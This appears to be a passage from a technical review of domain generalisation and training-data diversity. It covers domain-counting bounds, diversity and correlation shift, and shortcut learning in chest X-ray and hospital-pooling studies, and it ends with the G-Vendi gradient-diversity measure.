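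Dong and colleagues recommend prioritizing source diversity over the choice of algorithm, but the recommendation doesn't cover their third task, sentiment analysis of video clips. Two of its corpora, MOSI and MOSEI, are English opinion videos from YouTube. The third, CH-SIMS, has clips from Chinese films and television. On CH-SIMS, plain training reached 62.8% with MOSI alone, 63.7% with MOSEI alone and 63.9% with both. Using both English corpora doubled the number of training domains but added almost nothing because the two are so alike.

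The benchmark also includes CLIP, without any training on the source domains. The largest version scored 91.1% on HAC, close to the 92.8% of models trained on the test domain, but only 33.0% on EPIC-Kitchens. A likely reason is that the web has many pictures of animals and cartoons but much less first-person footage of people doing kitchen tasks.

### A bound that counts domains

Theory can separate the number of domains from the number of examples. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues compares one source with one target. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, instead treat domains as random draws from a large population of domains, much as examples are random draws from one domain. Their domain generalisation error is the classifier's expected error across that population minus its average training error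 on the sources. For m source domains with n examples each, it is at most

2R + (2q/m) Σ Rᵢ + O(√(ln(2/δ)/n)) + O(√(ln(2/δ)/(m · Inv² · K))),

with probability at least 1 − 3δ. The R terms are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. R does this at the level of whole domains and Rᵢ for the examples of domain i. The constant q limits how quickly the loss can change with the prediction. Inv is larger when the network's internal representation makes the domains look alike, and K is a lower limit on the curvature of the space in which that representation lies.

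Only the last term shrinks as domains are added, in proportion to 1/√m. It falls to 58% of its single-source value with three sources and to 41% with six. More examples from the same domains don't change it, so a million scans from one hospital still count as a single draw. Adding a second kitchen of the same size would double m but not n, the number of examples in each domain, so in this bound the benefit comes from the extra domain rather than the doubled number of clips.

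The bound holds only under strong assumptions. The source domains must be independent draws from the same population as the test domains, but developers usually use whatever datasets exist. Inputs with the same internal representation must also have the same label in every domain. Even then, the bound applies to the average over the population, so adding sources may not help on any particular domain. Like the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, it is only an upper limit.

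Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the number of source domains, m, on three image collections with four domains each. PACS shows seven classes as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, and Digits-DG combines four collections of digits. They trained a standard pretrained network, ResNet-18, on one, two, three and six source domains. Three of the six were artificial, made with MixStyle, which blends the style statistics of two real domains. In most cases the domain generalisation error fell as m grew.

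This experiment has the same confound as the multimodal benchmark, because three sources contain about three times as many images as one. The six-source setting is a weak test of the bound because blends of existing domains are not new draws from the population. The experiment also measures the test error minus the average training error. If more varied training data is harder to fit, the training error rises, and this gap can shrink without any improvement on the new domain.

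There were two exceptions. The error fluctuated with no clear trend when the test domain was photographs from PACS, and the number of sources made little difference when it was clipart from Office-Home. Wang and colleagues suggest that the photographs may be so similar to the source domains that extra sources were unnecessary, and that the clipart may be so unlike them that extra sources could not help. These opposite explanations are both plausible, but the researchers did not measure how similar the domains were. Pretraining might also explain the result for photographs, since ResNet-18 is normally pretrained on photographs from ImageNet.

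### Diversity shift and correlation shift

The number of training domains does not measure what each domain contributes. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) splits the difference between training and test data into two parts, which helps explain why extra domains work only sometimes. It considers features that do not determine the label, such as the colour of a handwritten digit. Let p(z) be how common the feature value z is in the training data, and p(y|z) the share of examples with that value that have label y. Let q(z) and q(y|z) be the same quantities for the test data.

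Diversity shift comes from the values that occur in only one of the two sets, which form the region S:

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz.

Correlation shift comes from the values that occur in both sets but go with different labels. These shared values form the region T:

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Both range from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either set. For a feature with discrete values, such as a few colours, the integrals become sums.

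Suppose a classifier has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). In the training data, half the digits are red and half are green, and 90% of the red digits are low, compared with 10% of the green ones. In the test data, 20% of the digits are red, 20% are green and 60% are blue. The link between colour and label has flipped, so 10% of the red digits and 90% of the green ones are low. Half the blue digits are low.

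Blue is the only color that appears in just one of the sets, so the diversity shift is ½ × 0.6 = 0.3. For red, the square root is √(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.316 and the label shares differ by a total of |0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9| = 1.6. Their product is 0.506. Green gives the same value, so the correlation shift is ½ × (0.506 + 0.506) = 0.51.

The table shows what happens when a developer doubles the training data in different ways:

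| Added training data | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| More digits like the first ones | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Blue digits, half of them low | 0 | 0.36 |
| Red and green digits, with 80% of red and 20% of green low | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Red and green digits, with 10% of red and 90% of green low | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Adding blue digits to the training data removes the diversity shift. It also lowers the correlation shift, but only because red and green digits make up a smaller share of the data. Among red digits, 90% are still low, so a classifier that relies on colour will get most red and green test digits wrong.

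Adding a domain with nearly the same link between colour and label changes little, but adding one with the opposite link makes colour useless for predicting the label in the pooled data. Extra domains can therefore remove a diversity shift if they contain the missing values, but they substantially reduce a correlation shift only if the misleading link differs between domains. An added domain can also introduce a new misleading link, as the second hospital did for the pneumonia network.

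In some benchmarks, all the training domains share the same correlation. In the version of CelebA that Ye and colleagues use, a classifier has to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Women make up 96% of the blond people in one training domain and 92% in the other. Training on both domains instead of the first alone lowers that share only to 94%, while in the test data it is 50%.

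To estimate the two shifts in real datasets, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell which set an example came from, given the example and its label, and use the network's internal features as z. This resembles the proxy A-distance with labels added. Some of their estimates:

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
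| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Coloured digits | 0.00 | 0.55 |

In most datasets, the shift is almost entirely of one kind. PACS and Office-Home, where Wang and colleagues mostly saw gains from extra sources, have only diversity shift. These estimates of shift are rough. For PACS, they ranged from 0.49 to 2.68 depending on the network and the data split, although the true value cannot exceed 1.

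The method was more accurate on coloured digits, where Ye and colleagues controlled the link between colour and label. As they made the link in the test data more like the one in the training data, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0.00. The Wasserstein distance stayed between 0.06 and 0.08, and maximum mean discrepancy never exceeded 0.01. Neither measure uses labels, so neither could detect a change in which labels go with which colours.

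Ye and colleagues also compared plain training with 15 specialised methods, and none did better than plain training on both kinds of shift. On the coloured digits, plain training scored 29.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain, reached 60.2%. On the more realistic datasets with correlation shift, CelebA and NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles), no method beat plain training by more than 2.2 percentage points.

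### Shapes in unseen colours

The coloured digits show how a shortcut breaks, but adding domains to a real dataset changes many things at once. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (del Río, Raymond-Sáez and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial scenes to change one property of the training data at a time. Each picture shows 3 to 10 cubes, cylinders and spheres that differ in colour, size and material. The model receives the picture and a description of the objects with some properties masked, such as "large [?] metallic cylinder", and has to fill in the gaps.

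In the training data, some colours appeared on cubes but never on cylinders, and others on cylinders but never on cubes. Spheres came in every colour. The OOD test used the missing combinations. The model had seen every colour and every shape, so the test had no diversity shift in either property, only a change in which shapes went with which colours.

With eight colours, the model identified the shapes of cubes and cylinders with 99.6% accuracy on familiar combinations and 0.6% on unseen ones. Random guessing among three shapes would give 33%. The model had evidently learned to predict shape from colour, which gives the wrong answer for every unseen combination.

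Then del Río and colleagues raised the number of colours in the training data and kept the number of pictures at 75,000:

| Colours in training | Shape, familiar combinations | Shape, unseen combinations | Colour, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.6% | 50.5% |
| 27 | 96.9% | 1.5% | 67.5% |
| 64 | 96.9% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| 125 | 96.1% | 81.8% | 67.0% |
| 216 | 96.3% | 90.0% | 77.9% |

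Accuracy rose by 89 points on unseen combinations and fell by about 3 points on familiar ones. The training set was the same size in every row, so its size cannot explain the gain. A separate experiment varied only the size. With eight colours, accuracy on unseen combinations fell from 2.1% with an eighth of the pictures to 0.6% with all of them. With 216 colours, it was 81.0% with a quarter of the pictures. With an eighth, it was only 43.3%, and accuracy on familiar combinations also dropped, to 45.1%, so varied data still needs a minimum size.

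Two other changes to the training data helped less. The first, burstiness, limits each picture to at most three colours, although the whole training set contains many more. It raised shape accuracy on unseen combinations by up to 14.8 points, from 48.5% to 63.3% with 64 colours, but made the model worse at naming colours, by 14.3 points with 64 colours and 20.6 with 216. The second, a latent intervention that randomly shifted the hue of the whole picture during training, raised shape accuracy by up to 15.3 points, again with 64 colours. With eight colours, neither change helped, and accuracy stayed below 1%. Both seem to add to the effect of having many colours without replacing it.

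### Mutual information between attributes

Why does a wider range of colours teach a model about shape? The analysis by del Río and colleagues centres on mutual information, which measures how much one property reveals about another:

I = Σ P(s, c) log₂ [P(s, c) / (P(s) P(c))],

where P(s, c) is the share of objects with shape s and colour c. It is 0 if the two are independent. Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides it by a figure based on the entropies of the two properties, often their average.

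A scene might contain only cubes and cylinders, equally common, in eight equally common colours. If four colours appear only on cubes and the other four only on cylinders, colour completely determines shape and the mutual information is 1 bit. The entropies are 1 bit for shape and 3 bits for colour, which average 2 bits, so NMI is 1/2 = 0.5. If four of the eight colours appear equally on both shapes, NMI falls to 0.25, and if all eight do, it is 0.

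NMI can also fall simply because there are more colours. With 216 colours, each on only one shape, colour still determines shape completely, but its higher entropy lowers NMI to 0.23. To separate this effect from a real weakening of the link between colour and shape, del Río and colleagues fixed the number of colours at 8, 64 or 216 and varied how many appeared on both cubes and cylinders.

Across these datasets, the Pearson correlation between the NMI of the training data and shape accuracy on unseen combinations was −0.79, so NMI explained about 62% of the variation. At similar NMI, datasets with more colours still gave better results, so the strength of the link between shape and colour does not account for the whole effect of diversity.

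With eight colours, narrowing the network reduced accuracy on unseen combinations to 0%, and with 216 colours, doubling its width raised accuracy from 90.0% to 93.5%. These results are evidence against one possible mechanism, that a model with too little capacity to memorise every pairing of colour and shape has to learn shape separately.

The evidence better fits the explanation that models learn to represent shape separately from colour when colour is a poor predictor of shape in the training data. A model then gains little from representing the two together, while a separate representation of shape can be applied to any colour. To test this, del Río and colleagues compared models' internal representations of matching objects. If a model represents shape separately, the difference between its representations of a red cube and a red cylinder should point in the same direction as the difference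 between those of a green cube and a green cylinder. The cosine between such differences correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on unseen combinations, and it was higher for training sets with lower NMI. These correlations across trained models support the explanation but don't prove it.

NMI is a rare example of a number computed from the training data alone that closely tracks OOD accuracy. But the researchers knew which two properties mattered, because they had built the test to break the link between them, and they had exact labels for both. With a real dataset, someone would first have to guess which feature might become a shortcut and then label it. The study also varied only colour, the property that misled the model, so it does not show whether more sizes or materials would have helped with shape.

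## Chest X-rays: diversity scores that failed to rank training sets

Del Río and colleagues could relate one number to OOD accuracy because they had built the shortcut themselves and knew which two properties to compare. A hospital collecting X-rays would not know this and would have to use general diversity measures, such as the Vendi score. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) tested whether these measures can identify the better training sets. They built several training sets for the same task, trained classifiers on them, and computed the Spearman correlation between each diversity measure and the classifiers' AUROC.

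Nine of the sets came from MorphoMNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which software thins, thickens, fractures or swells the strokes. Five of these sets each held only plain digits or only one altered kind, and four combined plain digits with one altered kind. The other five sets came from PadChest, a collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays from one Spanish hospital with radiologists' reports. The task was to detect pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. One set held all the training images, one held only women, one held only men, and two each held images from only one of the hospital's two scanners, made by Philips and Imaging Dynamics. For each set, the researchers trained five ResNet-50 networks from random weights, so that earlier training on other images could not make up for missing variety.

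The study compared eight measures. Three were Vendi scores, computed from the raw pixels, the directions of edges in the image, and the features of the Inception network. The fourth, the Inception Score, is high when Inception classifies each image confidently and the images spread over many classes. Two more used the reports, one measuring overlap in wording and the other similarity in meaning (the average cosine between embeddings). The seventh used metadata such as age, sex and scanner. These seven need only the training set. The eighth, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) between the training and test sets, is a dataset distance.

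The paper prints the FID formula with a plus sign before the last term, where the standard formula has a minus. With the plus sign, a dataset compared with itself would get 4 Tr(Σ) instead of 0. One reported value is only 0.57, so the calculations presumably used the standard formula.

### Three Vendi scores, three winners

| PadChest training set | Images | With pneumothorax | Vendi, pixels | Vendi, edges | Vendi, Inception | FID to test set | AUROC |
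|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86,460 | 306 | 2.96 | 28.49 | 5.24 | 0.57 | 0.796 |
| Women | 42,823 | 110 | 3.09 | 27.46 | 5.19 | 2.81 | 0.762 |
| Men | 43,625 | 196 | 2.75 | 21.94 | 5.07 | 2.86 | 0.813 |
| Philips scanner | 43,047 | 270 | 2.87 | 23.50 | 6.07 | 9.82 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner | 43,413 | 36 | 2.56 | 23.29 | 3.96 | 13.17 | 0.546 |

The women's training set is the most diverse by pixels, the full set by edges, and the Philips set by Inception features. The men's set gave the best classifier but ranks fourth, fifth and fourth on these three scores. A developer who relied on the Inception score would have chosen the Philips set and lost 0.16 in AUROC.

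None of the image and metadata measures that work without a reference set had a correlation above 0.4 with AUROC. FID, which needs a reference set, did better, and the semantic similarity of the reports reached a correlation of 0.8. But that similarity rounds to 0.52 for all five training sets, so the high correlation depends on differences in the third decimal place. Sourget and colleagues conclude that the reference-free image and metadata measures may not be suitable for choosing a training set, and that the result for the reports needs further experiments.

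FID had an advantage over the other scores because the test set was a random fifth of the same collection, so the full training set was bound to be closest to it. A developer preparing for an unknown hospital would have no test images to compare the training set with.

### How far five training sets can go

Five training sets can be ordered in 120 ways. If a measure is unrelated to performance, all are equally likely, and eight give a rank correlation of 0.8 or more while eight give −0.8 or less. A correlation of 0.8 therefore has a two-sided p-value of 16/120, or about 0.13, and a correlation of 0.7 has a p-value of 0.23. Only a perfect correlation would have a p-value below 0.05. If eight independent measures were all unrelated to performance, the chance that at least one would reach 0.8 is about 42%.

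The low correlations are just as uncertain. The full set and the men's set differ by 0.017 in AUROC, while the standard deviations across the five networks are 0.014 and 0.011. The next table gives the correlations calculated from the published figures, first with the published order and then with these two sets swapped:

| Ranking by | Published order | Full set and men swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score, pixels | 0.3 | 0.5 |
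| Vendi score, edges | 0 | 0.4 |
| Vendi score, Inception | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Inception Score | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Metadata | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| FID | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Number of pneumothorax images | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Metadata diversity goes from failing to predicting fairly well because of one swap in the ranking, which could be due to chance. The last row, the number of pneumothorax images, isn't one of the study's measures, but it ranks the sets at least as well as every reference-free image or metadata measure in both columns. The Imaging Dynamics set had only 36 such images, which by itself could explain an AUROC near guessing. The count can't explain everything, since the men's set beat the Philips set despite having 74 fewer pneumothorax images.

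The MorphoMNIST task was too easy to separate the training sets clearly, although having nine sets should give firmer correlations. AUROC ranged from 0.989 to 0.994, with standard deviations of up to 0.003, so much of the ranking is noise. The pixel version of the Vendi score was highest for thin digits (38.2) and lowest for thick ones (13.9), yet the classifiers trained on those two sets tied for last place. Thin strokes share fewer pixels than thick ones, so the score was probably measuring stroke width.

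The two text measures had correlations of 0.52 and 0.58 with AUROC on the digits. But the text followed a template, as in "Image of a handwritten thin nine". The wording measure was 0.85 for every set with one kind of digit and 0.76 for every set with two, so its value depended only on whether a set was a mixture. The mixtures also had 120,000 images instead of 60,000.

### A scanner that predicts the disease

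In the PadChest training data, 0.63% of the Philips images show a pneumothorax, compared with 0.08% of the Imaging Dynamics images. A network that recognises the scanner can use it as a shortcut. The shortcut also works on the test images, because they came from the same hospital and have the same imbalance. Of the 77 test images with pneumothorax, 74 came from the Philips scanner. Ranking the test images by scanner alone gives an AUROC of 0.734, which is higher than either single-scanner classifier's score.

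Sourget and colleagues also report a separate AUROC for each scanner's test images, which shows how much the shortcut contributed. The classifier trained on all the images scored 0.796 on the whole test set but only 0.636 on the Philips images and 0.525 on the Imaging Dynamics images. The overall score compares every diseased image with every healthy one, and 49% of these pairs consist of a Philips image with pneumothorax and a healthy Imaging Dynamics image. For the overall score to reach 0.796, the classifier must have scored the diseased image higher in at least 95% of those pairs.

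The Philips-only classifier could not learn this shortcut, since all its training images came from one scanner. Its overall AUROC was 0.144 lower than that of the classifier trained on everything, but on Philips images the difference was only 0.029. Most of the apparent benefit of the second scanner therefore came from telling the scanners apart, which would be useless or harmful in a hospital where scanners and patients are matched differently. The shortcut also inflated the correlation between FID and AUROC, because the training sets with the largest distances were the ones without it. If the five classifiers are ranked by their AUROC on Philips images alone, the correlation for FID drops from 0.7 to 0.5, and the correlation for the Inception Score rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

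Sourget and colleagues found the shortcut with data maps, which track individual examples through training. After each pass over the training data, they recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class of each test image. An image's confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation. An image with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 over four passes has a confidence of 0.2 and a variability of 0.07. On the map, easy images lie at high confidence and low variability. The method originally mapped training examples, but mapping test images shows how the network handles a group that is missing from the training set.

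When trained on all the images, the network had unusually low confidence on three pneumothorax cases, the only three from the Imaging Dynamics scanner. When trained only on Philips images, it did better on those three, although it had never seen an image from their scanner. The two cases that then stood out were both from the Philips scanner. Three images are very few, but the healthy images, nearly 11,000 from each scanner, showed the same separation.

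The size of the imbalance makes this result plausible. The training loss weighted each pneumothorax image by about 280 to make up for the rarity of the disease. With that weight, a classifier that could see only the scanner would give every Philips image a pneumothorax probability of about 0.64 and every Imaging Dynamics image about 0.19. A classifier that relied partly on the scanner would therefore tend to score a real pneumothorax lower on an Imaging Dynamics image.

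The researchers also interviewed a trainee radiologist, who named the scanner as the main source of diversity in chest X-rays because manufacturers process images differently. The patient's sex changes how common a disease is but not how it looks. Measured by FID, single-scanner sets were also three to five times as far from the test set as single-sex sets. The variety in scanners was also the source of the shortcut.

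Few of the study's comparisons are out-of-distribution (OOD). The classifier trained on men beat the one trained on women both on women (0.812 to 0.771) and on men (0.817 to 0.759). The larger number of pneumothorax images in the men's training set could explain this as well as any difference between the sexes. The transfers between scanners had only three diseased test images in one direction and only 36 diseased training images in the other.

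Chest drains are another shortcut for pneumothorax, besides scanners. Doctors treat the disease by inserting a drain, which is visible on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines this shortcut in the NIH collection. A training set could vary widely in patients and scanners and still have drains visible in many of its pneumothorax X-rays.

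### A second hospital that lowers accuracy

The same problem appears when a developer pools whole hospitals, as with the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often pooling does harm, using four public X-ray collections (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest). For each of nine labels, they trained one network on data from a single hospital and another on the same data plus data from a second hospital. They tested both networks on both hospitals, so the second network had seen data from every source in the test, which is the most favourable case for adding data.

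They measured worst-group accuracy by splitting the test images into four groups, the diseased and the healthy images from each hospital, and taking the lowest of the four accuracies. Twelve ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels gave 108 comparisons. Adding the second hospital's training images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of them, or 43%. When they cut the pooled set to the size of the single hospital's, the share rose to 51%. Some of the benefit of adding a hospital therefore came from having more images.

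Pneumothorax shows how the harm can arise. It appears in 9.25% of CheXpert images and 0.31% of PadChest images, so about 98% of the diseased images in the pooled data come from CheXpert. A network can do well by labeling CheXpert images diseased and PadChest images healthy. This rule correctly classifies diseased CheXpert images and healthy PadChest images, which Compton and colleagues call the shortcut group, but misclassifies the leftover group of healthy CheXpert images and diseased PadChest images. If the network uses the rule, accuracy should rise in the shortcut group and fall in the leftover group. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell.

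Worst-group accuracy is imperfect evidence here because it depends on the threshold at which a network calls an image diseased. Adding a hospital with little disease can make a network call fewer images diseased, which lowers its accuracy on diseased images even if it ranks patients as well as before. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 0.16, so most of the networks were already missing most cases in some group. It is harder to explain this way why accuracy moved in opposite directions in the shortcut and leftover groups, since a change of threshold would move accuracy on diseased images in the same direction for both hospitals.

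Networks can easily identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Given only the middle 8 × 8 pixels of an X-ray, a network distinguished MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy, and identified which of the four datasets it came from with 73% accuracy. The internal features of networks trained to detect disease also identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from their training data, but predicted the disease with only 70–80% accuracy.

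A disease's prevalence in the added hospital, divided by its prevalence in the original one, can be calculated before training and helped to predict the damage. For most diseases, the lower this ratio, the worse the change in worst-group accuracy. Predictions from a regression on the logarithm of the ratio, with a separate line for each label, had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes. However, the lines have 18 coefficients in total, and if the researchers fitted them to the 108 averages, random data would give a correlation of about 0.4. The ratio comes from the labels and doesn't measure the spread of images or the distance between them. The seven reference-free measures on PadChest ignored the labels, apart from what the reports reveal about them.

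The standard remedy is to balance the hospitals by dropping healthy images from the one with less disease until the prevalences match. Balancing improved 45 of the 47 combinations in which adding a second hospital had hurt, but only 33 of those 45 then beat the single hospital. In 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse, probably because it discards data. Matching PadChest to CheXpert for pneumothorax, for example, would remove about 97% of the PadChest images. Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 27% of the comparisons, but in 16% when the pooled sets were first cut to the size of the single hospital's, so that balancing no longer reduced the amount of data.

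A recent mammography study is close to a worst case for adding training data from new sources. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, started with 5,997 examinations from a Canadian screening programme, of which 149 were suspicious. They added abnormal cases, but no normal ones, from two public collections, and kept the test set from the Canadian programme. AUROC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with the first collection, 0.640 with the second and 0.620 with both. Because every outside image was abnormal, its origin revealed its label, and a classifier could identify the origin almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998). This shortcut did not help on the test set, which had a single origin. The outside images may also have lowered AUROC by displacing abnormal Canadian ones, because every training batch contained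 20 abnormal images.

### Choosing which hospital to add

A measure of distance between datasets might distinguish the additions that help from those that hurt. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) tested this with intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. The task was to predict from the first day's data whether a patient would die, using 1,500 patients per hospital for training and 400 for testing. Adding data from one hospital raised AUROC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

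Their most useful distance resembles the proxy A-distance. They trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart and averaged the probability it gave to the correct hospital over the training hospital's patients. Across all pairs of hospitals, the correlation between this score and the change in AUROC from training elsewhere was −0.30, so the score explained 9% of the variation. The p-value of 0.0005 treats pairs that share a hospital as independent. Including the outcome labels barely changed the correlation (−0.300 against −0.301). Distances based on age, sex, race and death rates had no significant correlation with the change in AUROC.

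Shen and colleagues then used the score to choose training data for two of the hospitals. At hospital 199, a logistic regression trained on local data had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. A mixture of all the hospitals, the most varied choice, left it unchanged at 0.842. These differences are small for a test set of 400 patients, in which perhaps 20 to 40 died.

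The same three hospitals were also closest to the other target, hospital 443, and two of the three furthest were the same. The score may reflect whether a hospital is a good or bad source of training data for any target, rather than how well it matches a particular one. Hospital 73, where only 1.9% of patients died, is a possible example. Two targets with nearly the same closest and furthest hospitals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The result also depended on the model, since a neural network improved slightly on hospital 443 even with data from the three furthest hospitals.

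### Pooled hospitals and an unseen one

The studies by Compton, Hajishafiezahramini, Shen and their colleagues all test on a hospital that contributed training data, but developers also need to know how a model trained on pooled data performs at a new hospital. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) tested ten published models on 12 datasets from six countries and found that scores on public benchmarks overstate performance in other hospitals. With thresholds set to catch 95% of abnormal X-rays, the best models cleared only about a third of the normal ones.

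Pooling datasets did not improve performance on unseen data in a test on glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors can detect in photographs of the retina. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five kinds of network on three public datasets. Networks trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.913 on new images from that dataset and 0.702 on the other two. Training on two datasets, which provided more images and more variety, and testing on the third gave 0.695.

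Artificial variety did help. Rahman and colleagues raised AUROC on unseen datasets to 0.754 by randomly changing the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the training images more strongly. Converting all images to a common colour reference, which removes variety, did equally well at 0.755. Both methods stop a network from relying on colour, one by varying it at random and the other by fixing it. Adding a second dataset also adds colours, but they come with that dataset's own rate of disease. On a fourth dataset, all the networks performed at chance level. Even networks trained on that dataset were nearly at chance, so its labels may be at fault.

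In a Dutch study, pooling data from two hospitals brought a small gain. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, predicted which intensive-care patients would return or die within a week of discharge. At an Amsterdam university hospital, models trained on one of two other hospitals had AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.705, and a model trained on both had 0.711. The Amsterdam hospital's own model had 0.765, so pooling closed about a tenth of the gap between the better single-hospital model and the local one. The pooled model was also trained on more patients. Much of the gap was among heart-surgery patients, whom one of the two training hospitals does not treat.

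*Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) first trains a network on unlabelled images from two sites, then fits a linear pneumonia classifier on labelled images from one site and tests it on a third. Pretraining on more than one site raised AUROC at the unseen site by about 0.095. Because the pooled images have no labels and the labelled images all come from one site, the network sees the second site's scanners and patients but cannot learn that one hospital has more pneumonia. Penalising features that reveal the site made the site harder to identify but did not always raise AUROC.

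## Diversity of gradients: 300 training runs on inference and mathematics

The diversity measures that failed on the chest X-rays did not account for what a network would learn from each image. Jung, Han and colleagues (*Prismatic Synthesis*, 2025) scored the diversity of training sets using the changes their examples would make to a model's weights. They trained more than 300 models and found a rank correlation of about 0.9 between this score and performance on unseen benchmarks, both for natural language inference, a classification task, and for mathematics problems, where the model writes out a solution. This is probably the strongest evidence that a number computed from the training data alone can rank training sets by OOD performance.

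### When training on one example helps with another

A model's loss on an example measures how wrong it is. The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, is a list with one number per weight, which gives the change in the loss if that weight rose slightly. A training step on example z moves the weights θ a small distance against the gradient, to θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(z), where η is the step size. The loss on another example z′ then falls by about

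ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on z helps with z′. Training on z has no effect on z′ if the gradients are at right angles, and it hurts if they point in opposite directions. Jung and colleagues took this approximation from earlier work on the influence of training examples. They reasoned that when the test examples are unknown, training data with gradients in many directions should help with more of them.

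However, the formula by itself does not favour variety. Suppose there are two kinds of problem with gradients at right angles. The model's error on each kind starts at 1, the loss is half the squared error, and each training example halves the remaining error on its own kind. Two examples of the first kind leave errors of 0.25 and 1, for an average loss of 0.27. One example of each kind leaves two errors of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.125. The varied pair does better because a second example of the same kind reduces the loss less than the first. The formula leaves out this effect and would give both pairs the same average improvement.

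The advantage also depends on the test, and varied examples are the safer choice when we don't know what it will contain. If it contained only the first kind of problem, the two similar examples would be the better training set, with a loss of 0.03 instead of 0.125.

### G-Vendi step by step

Jung and colleagues call their measure G-Vendi. It takes four steps:

1. For each training example, with question x and answer y, compute the gradient of −log P(y|x), the loss of a small proxy model. The proxy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a public model with half a billion weights, which needs no further training.
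2. Divide the gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts.
3. Shorten it to 1,024 numbers. Each new number is the sum of all the gradient's entries with randomly chosen plus and minus signs, the same signs for every example. After rescaling, the dot product of two gradients stays the same up to a typical error of about 0.03.
4. Compute the Vendi score with these dot products as the similarities, which gives the effective number of distinct gradient directions.

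For 100,000 examples, the similarity matrix would have 10 billion entries. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, which a computer can handle easily. Because each gradient has only 1,024 entries, the score also cannot exceed 1,024, however large the dataset.

Problems with similar gradients are often solved in similar ways. In one of the paper's examples, Jenny has 6 Pokémon cards, Orlando has 2 more than Jenny, and Richard has three times as many as Orlando. The problem is to find how many they have in total. The nearest problem by embedding is also about Pokémon cards but requires a different calculation. The nearest by gradient is about lemons, but it is also solved by working out each person's number from someone else's and then adding the numbers.

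Unlike the Vendi score of a set of texts, G-Vendi depends on the answers as well as the questions, but it does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In a simple linear classifier with two classes, an example and a copy with the wrong label have gradients in exactly opposite directions, which the Vendi score treats as the same direction. The wrong copy would therefore count as a duplicate, although training on it counteracts training on the original.

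### Three hundred subsets of two synthetic pools

To keep data quality constant, Jung and colleagues drew all their training sets from one pool per task. They built each pool by showing the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct five examples at a time and asking it for new ones, with answers, until they had 1.5 million. The starting examples came from WANLI for inference and from GSM8K and MATH for mathematics.

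Random subsets of such a pool all have nearly the same diversity, so the researchers also used three other methods. For high diversity, they clustered the pool and sampled evenly across the clusters. For low diversity, they started from a few examples and kept adding similar ones. The third method was to mix existing subsets. They clustered and compared examples sometimes by gradient and sometimes by embedding, so that the subsets would vary on both gradient and embedding measures of diversity. They made 300 subsets in total, with 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples for mathematics and 10,000 or 50,000 for inference.

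They trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier, on each inference set and Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on each mathematics set. Each model then took seven benchmarks from outside the starting datasets. Because some benchmarks are much harder than others, Jung and colleagues divided each accuracy by that of a reference model, which had the same design but trained on the whole pool:

performance = average over benchmarks of (model's accuracy / reference model's accuracy).

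These are the Spearman correlations between each diversity measure and this performance:

| Measure | Language inference | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.893 | 0.899 |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 0.841 | 0.754 |
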